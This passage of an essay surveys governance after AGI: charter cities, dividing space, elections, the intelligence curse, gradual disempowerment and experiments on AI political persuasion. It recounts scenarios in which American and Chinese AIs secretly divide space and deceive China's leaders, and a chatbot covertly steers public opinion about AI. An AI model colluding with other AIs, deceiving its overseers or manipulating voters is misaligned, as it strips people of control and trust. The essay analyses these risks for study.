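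| Competing cities | Charter cities in "Peace Through Prophecy" | Defence is cheap, or a larger state protects the cities and lets them differ |
| Digital nations | "Digital Nations" | Territorial states do the policing and tolerate the new nations |
| Rule by a company | A possible power grab in *AI 2027* | Military AI obeys the company even against its home government |

The world government in *AI 2027* is possible because American-controlled AI is stronger than everyone else combined. It is therefore closer to an empire than to a federation of equals, whatever formal rights its members have.

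Charter cities depend on the continued consent of their host government. Honduras allowed investors to build zones with their own regulations, and a company called Próspera started one on the island of Roatán. In 2022 the Honduran congress repealed the law behind the zones. The company demanded billions of dollars in compensation through international arbitration, but arbitration is of little use against a government that stops respecting treaties. A city with its own robot army would be less vulnerable, but few governments would knowingly let a city build such an army on their land.

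The Order of Malta is perhaps the oldest precedent for a digital nation. It lost its island to Napoleon in 1798, but it still issues passports and has diplomatic relations with more than 100 countries. It runs hospitals and poses no threat to other countries. A digital nation that sheltered tax evaders or trained forbidden AI would be less welcome, and its servers would have to be in some country's territory.

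Companies have ruled countries before. In the early nineteenth century the British East India Company had an army of about 200,000 soldiers and governed much of India. But its charter, directors and shareholders were in Britain, so Parliament was able to transfer its powers to the Crown after the Indian rebellion of 1857. To keep similar power, a modern AI company would need to be able to resist such a takeover.

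Bostrom has proposed a model in which an AGI company remains under a state's authority. In one version, a publicly traded "AGI Corp" has its legal home in the United States, and private investors and governments from around the world buy shares. A country such as Kenya could get part of the profits without building its own AI. Its investment would be only as safe as American courts and politicians made it, so the model depends on the American state keeping its power over the company and using it fairly.

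### Who gets space?

Governments already control nearly all the land on Earth, but space has no inhabitants to inherit it, no police and no agreed borders. A scenario that divides space among countries therefore needs an argument for doing so.

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, makes the use of space the "province of all mankind" and bars states from appropriating celestial bodies. GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?* says it is unclear whether anyone can own what they extract. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* argues that until recently the treaty was understood to rule out private claims too, because private property needs a state to guarantee it.

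The United States has taken a more permissive view. A 2015 law lets Americans own the resources they extract in space, and the US-led Artemis Accords treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. The Stimson Center doubts this because the treaty also bans appropriation "by means of use", and points out that China and Russia haven't joined the accords. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers (2021) estimated that stronger property rights and other government measures could double private investment in space within eight years. *Space travel's new frontier*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, proposes renegotiating the treaty so that people and companies can own land on the Moon.

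Disputes over resources in space are now mostly about ice and metal. AGI would raise the stakes by adding the Sun's energy, which is about two billion times what reaches the Earth. Forethought warns that a country or company could use a temporary lead to take the solar system's unclaimed resources and then stay ahead. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* is less sure that the side with more energy would win, and would bet on a superintelligence on Earth over a less intelligent AI with a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

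MacAskill and Moorhouse think work on the legal framework for such claims should start now. They argue that some agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion, presumably because countries will share more willingly while they don't know who will be ahead. But treaties are slow. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends the example of Intelsat, an American-led satellite project that began under temporary agreements, which made other countries more willing to join. The permanent agreements took effect nine years later, a delay that would span 90 years' worth of new technology at a century of progress per decade.

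### Two ways to divide the galaxies

In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to divide space according to their strength, so the American AI gets most of it. The smaller share belongs to the Chinese AI, not to China. That AI regards the Chinese population as an annoyance, and China's leaders hear only a cover story about a peace treaty.

*AI 2040* gives claims to individuals. A commenter on the group's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, puts each person's share at about one ten-billionth of everything within reach. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the plan's possible provisions also include giving 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically, making people wait before they can sell, and releasing 10% of space at first, another 10% after a century and another after a millennium. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, the final tenth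 would be released after ten billion years. By then, the expansion of the universe would have carried most of today's reachable galaxies out of reach.

Governments might instead agree to give each country a share. thezvi is "100% fine with trading away half the lightcone", meaning half of the reachable universe, to get an agreement with China, but accepts that other people may not be. Even governments that wanted to be fair would have to choose a rule for dividing the galaxies. The table shows three ways to divide the galaxies within reach, roughly estimated at 20 billion, using approximate current population and GDP figures.

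| Country | By population | By GDP | Equal share for each UN member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 billion | 5.2 billion | 0.1 billion |
| China | 3.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 0.1 billion |
| India | 3.5 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Tuvalu | 24,000 | 11,000 | 0.1 billion |

If galaxies were divided among countries by GDP instead of population, China would get the same number and the United States would get six times as many. If every country got an equal share, Tuvalu would have about 10,000 galaxies for each of its 10,000 or so people, while India would have one for every 14 people.

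None of these rules is obviously right. Dividing shares by population is the easiest to defend, but the argument for it is really an argument for giving shares to people, with their governments as middlemen. Dividing them by GDP rewards countries for being rich when they sign the treaty. Giving every country an equal share treats borders as more important than people, although colonial officials drew many of those borders. The best argument for national shares is probably practical. Governments can block a deal, and they are more likely to accept one that gives them something.

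Enforcing any division would be even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and then might not want to get involved. The paper develops a proposal from the space supplement to *AI 2040* to put a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the solar system. The guard would always be stronger than anyone in the new colony. Colonists could live as they liked, except that the guard would stop them from seizing others' resources, creating suffering on an enormous scale or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It would also let no further probes leave without a copy of itself.

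The guard would maintain a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, which is how Weber defined a state, better than any present government does, and without belonging to a nation. Together, the guards would form a singleton. Forethought acknowledges that a flaw shared by all of them could be disastrous and that bad rules might last forever. It would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Colonists could vote to change the rules, but votes from the Andromeda galaxy would take at least 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way.

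National governments would have little to do in a civilization spread across galaxies. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers, so a French spacecraft in Andromeda would legally remain French. But messages from Paris would take 2.5 million years to reach its passengers' descendants, about eight times as long as our species has existed.

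## Elections and citizens' bargaining power

A state can keep its borders, courts and army after AGI while its citizens lose their say in how these are used. Regular elections don't rule this out. In Myanmar, Aung San Suu Kyi's party won a landslide in 2015 and formed a government. But the army had written the constitution, which let it appoint a quarter of parliament and choose the ministers for defence, home affairs and border affairs. When the party won again in 2020, the army alleged fraud, then seized power on the day the new parliament was due to meet.

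Voters had a real choice in both elections, but only over who would hold the offices that the army was willing to share. An election decides who rules if the winner can take control of the country's strongest forces, even when their commanders wanted someone else. After AGI, the strongest forces may well be AIs.

### The 2028 election in *AI 2027*

The United States is in a similar position in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the vice president's victory never forces the committee that controls superintelligence to give anything up. The losing campaign is a better test of voters' bargaining power, because the challenger wants Congress to take control of the AI. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, which mostly satisfies the public.

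If the challenger had won on that promise, the new president would presumably have gotten a seat on the committee, which has between ten and twenty members. But any change to the AI's goals needs the approval of the full committee, so a single unelected executive could have blocked the policy the country had just voted for.

The AI Futures Project considers two ways this could end. In one, committee members who favour democracy might alert Congress or the press. If the committee then split, neither side could turn all the AIs against Congress, and control might pass to Congress and eventually to the public. In the other, members who want power, or who fear that an investigation would expose their past crimes, might purge the rest, using a superintelligence's advice on how to do it safely. They could keep holding elections if the AI could manipulate public opinion well enough that their candidates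 always won. The project expects the struggle to be mostly over in 2028, before outsiders notice it. Voters might learn only years later that elections had stopped having any real effect.

The committee keeps the election fair partly because it fears how Congress, the courts and the public would react to a rigged one. That fear makes sense only if they could do something about it, so a fair election depends on citizens having some power other than voting.

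### The intelligence curse

The *intelligence curse* is an argument that AGI would take most of that other power away. Its premise is that rulers invest in people largely because they need them. If AI and robots can do what rulers need people for, rulers lose that reason to invest. The table lists these needs.

| What rulers need from people | What people get partly in return | What could replace people |
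|---|---|---|
| Skilled work | Schools and health care | AI and robots |
| Taxes on wages | Roads, courts and secure property, which help people earn more | Taxes on AI companies |
| Soldiers | Pensions, veterans' benefits and often the vote | Military robots |
| Officials who carry out orders | Salaries, and some power to refuse | AI administrators |

History gives the premise some support. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army rejected so many unfit recruits that politicians began to worry about how poor children ate. In 1906 Parliament allowed councils to provide school meals. But a newly elected Labour MP introduced the bill, so working men's votes probably helped it pass, along with the army's need for healthy soldiers.

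Governments can't be looking after people only because they need their work or military service. American pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet the government spends a large share of national income on them. They vote in large numbers, and younger voters expect to be old one day. Proponents of the intelligence curse argument accept this and say rulers also care about people who can remove them through elections or revolts, so the argument also depends on the premise that AGI would weaken these threats.

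Robot soldiers would almost certainly make revolts harder. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots would refuse such an order only if somebody had trained them to. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich extend the vote to the poor because the poor might otherwise revolt, so rulers with robot soldiers would have no reason to extend it. Taking the vote away from people who already have it is riskier than refusing to extend it, because somebody has to act first and might fail, though superintelligent advice could greatly reduce that risk.

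Proponents also argue that competition between states would put generous ones at a disadvantage, since money given to citizens can't go into chips and factories. The size of the disadvantage depends on what the government promises. Suppose two countries start out equal, and each could double its output every year by reinvesting all of it. If one of them gives its citizens a tenth of its output every year, its economy will be 40% smaller than its rival's after ten years. If it instead gives them the same amount every year as it did in the first, its economy will be 10% smaller. A country in an arms race could therefore keep its people comfortable without falling far behind, but not if it gave them a constant share of its output.

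### Evidence from oil states

A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work, so its citizens already lack one source of bargaining power. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared two such states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the resource money.

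Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what the rulers feared. Oman's sultan had come to power during a left-wing rebellion and had good reason to win people over. If they are right, he used oil money to build clinics because he feared revolt. A ruler with a robot army would have less to fear from revolt, and so less reason to provide such services.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil also weakens democracy. In 2001, Michael Ross compared data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil. In some of their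 tests, countries became more democratic.

In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, splitting it by period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and after that, dictatorships with oil were less likely to become democracies. This seems to plausibly reconcile most of the results, though choosing a dividing line after seeing the data makes it easier to find a pattern.

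The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is stronger than the evidence that it brings down established democracies. Oil may even help some democracies. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that the rich have less to fear from poor voters when the government can pay for benefits with oil revenue instead of taxing the rich. Venezuela, for example, stayed democratic through the 1970s, when generals ruled most of South America. AI profits could similarly make elections less threatening to the rich, as long as there was enough money to satisfy everyone.

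Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It adopted parliamentary government in 1884 and universal suffrage in 1913, decades before companies found oil there in 1969. By then it also had honest officials and a press that watched them. In research on oil discoveries elsewhere, countries that were already fairly democratic also mostly avoided the damage.

But Norway tests only half of the argument, because its government still needs its citizens. Oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and most of the rest comes from people and businesses. Norway also drafts both men and women into its army. Its history shows that a democracy can handle a great deal of money that its citizens didn't earn, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a democracy could last if its government no longer needed them.

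Kuwait is closer to that situation, because oil provides around 90% of its government's revenue. Kuwaitis have elected a parliament, with interruptions, since the 1960s, and it often made trouble for ministers. In 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. The comparison with Norway isn't exact, because Kuwait was never a full democracy. But Kuwaitis pay no income tax, so they couldn't have put pressure on the emir by withholding it.

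### Gradual disempowerment

The intelligence curse concerns rulers who stop needing the public. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even the rulers could lose control, without any AI seizing power or any institution closing. They say the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of the three can run without human participation. AI could weaken both people's ability to steer these systems and the systems' need for human participation.

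People influence what companies make by spending their wages. As AI takes over the work, more of the spending comes from other buyers, so shoppers have less influence even though shops stay open.

Culture has always needed living people to pass it on. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. An idea that harms its followers tends to lose them. If AIs wrote most of the articles and songs and provided much of people's companionship, such an idea could keep spreading even if its human followers fared badly.

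The state no longer depends on people's taxes and service, as in the intelligence curse. Laws might also become so complicated that legislators need an AI to explain them. People would still elect legislators, but the legislators would understand little of what the government did.

Each of these changes can speed up the others, even if nobody wants power over the country. Suppose one AI company comes to pay a third of a country's taxes, and the government becomes reluctant to regulate it. Most voters also get their news from the company's chatbots, which gradually make its products seem normal and its critics seem odd. Voters then choose politicians who loosen the rules, the company automates more jobs, and it pays an even larger share of the taxes.

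When the economy, culture or the state stops serving people, they usually correct it by using one of the other two. For example, voters make governments regulate companies, and journalists expose corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about all three ceasing to serve people at the same time, because people would then have none left to correct the others with.

### Would people let it happen?

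In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out strikes, protest movements and political conflict. People also react to what they expect. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the belief that AGI is coming could cause a political upheaval before AGI arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

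This is a good objection for the early years, while a strike can still close ports and hospitals, but it gets weaker as machines take over the work. Resistance would therefore have the best chance before most people had lost much, when it is hardest to organise. An upheaval could also end in a dictatorship that promised to protect people from AI.

The rough notes published as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argue that a small group of people would probably stay in charge unless AI is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users don't want. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to people who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. The presidents of America and China and the heads of AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to agree on a way to prevent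 it. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The distinction matters a great deal to presidents but much less to ordinary voters, who would lose their influence either way. According to the notes, competition and market forces could indeed concentrate power in this way without a coup. Their view of the timing is more optimistic, because a gradual problem gives people a chance to understand it and respond with the help of powerful AI. Such a response would require people to still have enough influence to secure it by the time they understand the problem.

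### Could AI represent people better?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might do much better. Present institutions also leave much room for improvement. A member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents and can't know what most of them think about most bills. A personal AI could know its user's views on every bill and explain what each bill would do.

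*Generative AI voting* tested a simple version of this by having language models vote in place of real people, using data from three American presidential elections and a city's vote on local projects. It concludes that fair ways of combining votes can work despite the models' biases and inconsistencies. But an AI that bases a vote on someone's age, interests and opinions can't predict when that person would have changed their mind, and election campaigns are partly meant to change minds.

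Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates to speak for individuals. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that these wouldn't be enough. A citizen who sues a giant company today probably faces better lawyers than her own, but they are human, and she might outwit them. With AI, the company could buy far more thinking than she could. Its AIs could also follow a single strategy, while citizens' personal AIs would serve millions of people who want different things. The essay concludes that people would still need something like a state, designed to strengthen its citizens.

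A reader commenting on the essay proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, and that these AIs debate in a parliament as large as the population. That would deal with the inequality, but whoever ran the system would have much the same power as the committee in *AI 2027*. Even an AI that governed wisely and kindly would represent people only if they could overrule or replace it when they disagreed with it, including when they were wrong.

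### When AI can change what voters want

An honest vote count would mean little if the winner had chosen what the voters wanted. Jan Kulveit compares people among much more capable AIs to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They may use threats or tricks, but often they need only point out consequences or show her something new. She will probably also pick up their religion and their feelings about their country without anyone trying to persuade her.

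Kulveit suggests that adults might need legal protection from some kinds of influence, as children have now. A reader replied that modern societies already have some such protections, for example against addiction, and remain mostly free. The comparison with children may exaggerate how easily adults can be influenced, since adults hold political opinions more firmly than five-year-olds do. It is also too optimistic, because most children have parents who love them and expect them to grow up.

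Experiments find that present-day AI has large effects by the standards of political persuasion, but is far from controlling people's opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. In an earlier version of the paper, also from 2025, talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than reading a message it had written. This was 41% more, which implies shifts of about 10 points for a conversation and 7 for a message. Between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

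Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their American studies don't rule out an advantage for conversation, but they are a reason not to assume it works equally well everywhere. It also seems harder to change people's views of candidates than of policies. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, chatbots moved people's feelings about the presidential candidates by only two or three points out of 100.

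AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some participants talked to an AI about a real petition, on an issue such as nuclear disarmament, while a control group talked to one about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by more than 10 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions the most weren't the ones that won the most signatures, so opinion polls could miss some of AI's political influence.

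*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert persuaders in written conversations, so human campaigners may be unable to compete with it.

Telling people that they are reading AI output doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on policies by 9.74 points out of 100, and labelling them as AI made no significant difference. But a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. A government that wanted to steer opinion through a chatbot would therefore have a good reason to keep the chatbot's instructions secret.

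The Oxford Internet Institute points out that few people may want long political conversations with a chatbot outside an experiment. Repeated conversations might also add little. If a monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect lasted until the next one, the total would level off at about 17 points. But the experiments tested single conversations with models well short of superintelligence. An assistant that someone consults every day for years, about work and marriage as well as politics, could have a very different effect, and no experiment has lasted that long.

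Voters who learn something new should sometimes vote differently, so changing their minds isn't always manipulation. But LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's most persuasive arguments contained a lot of information and tended to be the least accurate.

One test is whether voters would have moved just as far the other way if the AI's owner had wanted the opposite result. If so, the result mostly reflected the owner's wishes. Competition between parties with equally good AIs reduces this danger because their efforts partly cancel out, but it doesn't help on questions where all the available AIs push in the same direction. In *AI 2027*, both candidates get equal help, but the public version of the AI also has instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. The committee has the most to lose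 on the question of who should control AI.

### Safeguards

Proposals to protect democracy after AGI mostly fall into three groups, which guard against different dangers.

| Safeguard | What it would have to prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law | A coup by the people who command the AI | They change the law first, or secretly change the AI |
| Control shared among many bodies | One faction using the best AI against everyone else | The bodies collude, or all rely on the same compromised AI |
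| Assets that citizens hold directly | A government that cuts off its opponents' income | The government cancels their titles or builds machines of its own |

An AI that followed the law could refuse to take part in a coup, as the Soviet Alpha unit did in 1991. It would also have to refuse to help anyone secretly alter the goals of the next AI, because otherwise a plotter could wait for the next version. Cases in which the plotters follow legal procedure are harder. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required. But the police had arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the rest. An AI that only counted votes would have accepted the result. If it had also judged whether the vote was free, it might have saved the republic, but it would also have had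 the power to overturn elections.

Sharing control makes plots harder to keep secret. If 20 people know about a plot and each has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the plot has about a 12% chance of staying secret. With 100 people, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. These figures overstate the chance of exposure, because real plotters would choose accomplices who were unlikely to talk. A whistleblower also needs a court or a parliament that can still act. *AI 2040* relies on shared control, and Rodriguez and Cox say it also aims to keep the process reversible. Elections make the choice of government reversible, since voters can correct a mistake a few years later.

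Owning assets would give citizens an income that didn't depend on the next budget, and perhaps a way to strike by switching off their machines. Suppose citizens own 30% of the machines in an economy that doubles every year, and half of them join a strike. Output falls by 15%, but if output from the other machines keeps doubling every year, total output returns to its old level in about 12 weeks. For a strike to do enough damage to matter, citizens would need to own most of the machines, or some part of the system that nobody could quickly replace.

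None of these safeguards would stop an AI from changing what voters want. The AI Futures Project suggests that AIs should have transparent principles for what advice they give. This rule would be more useful if it covered every instruction given to a public chatbot. In *AI 2027*, that would include the instructions to improve public feeling about AI, which are in place six months before the election.
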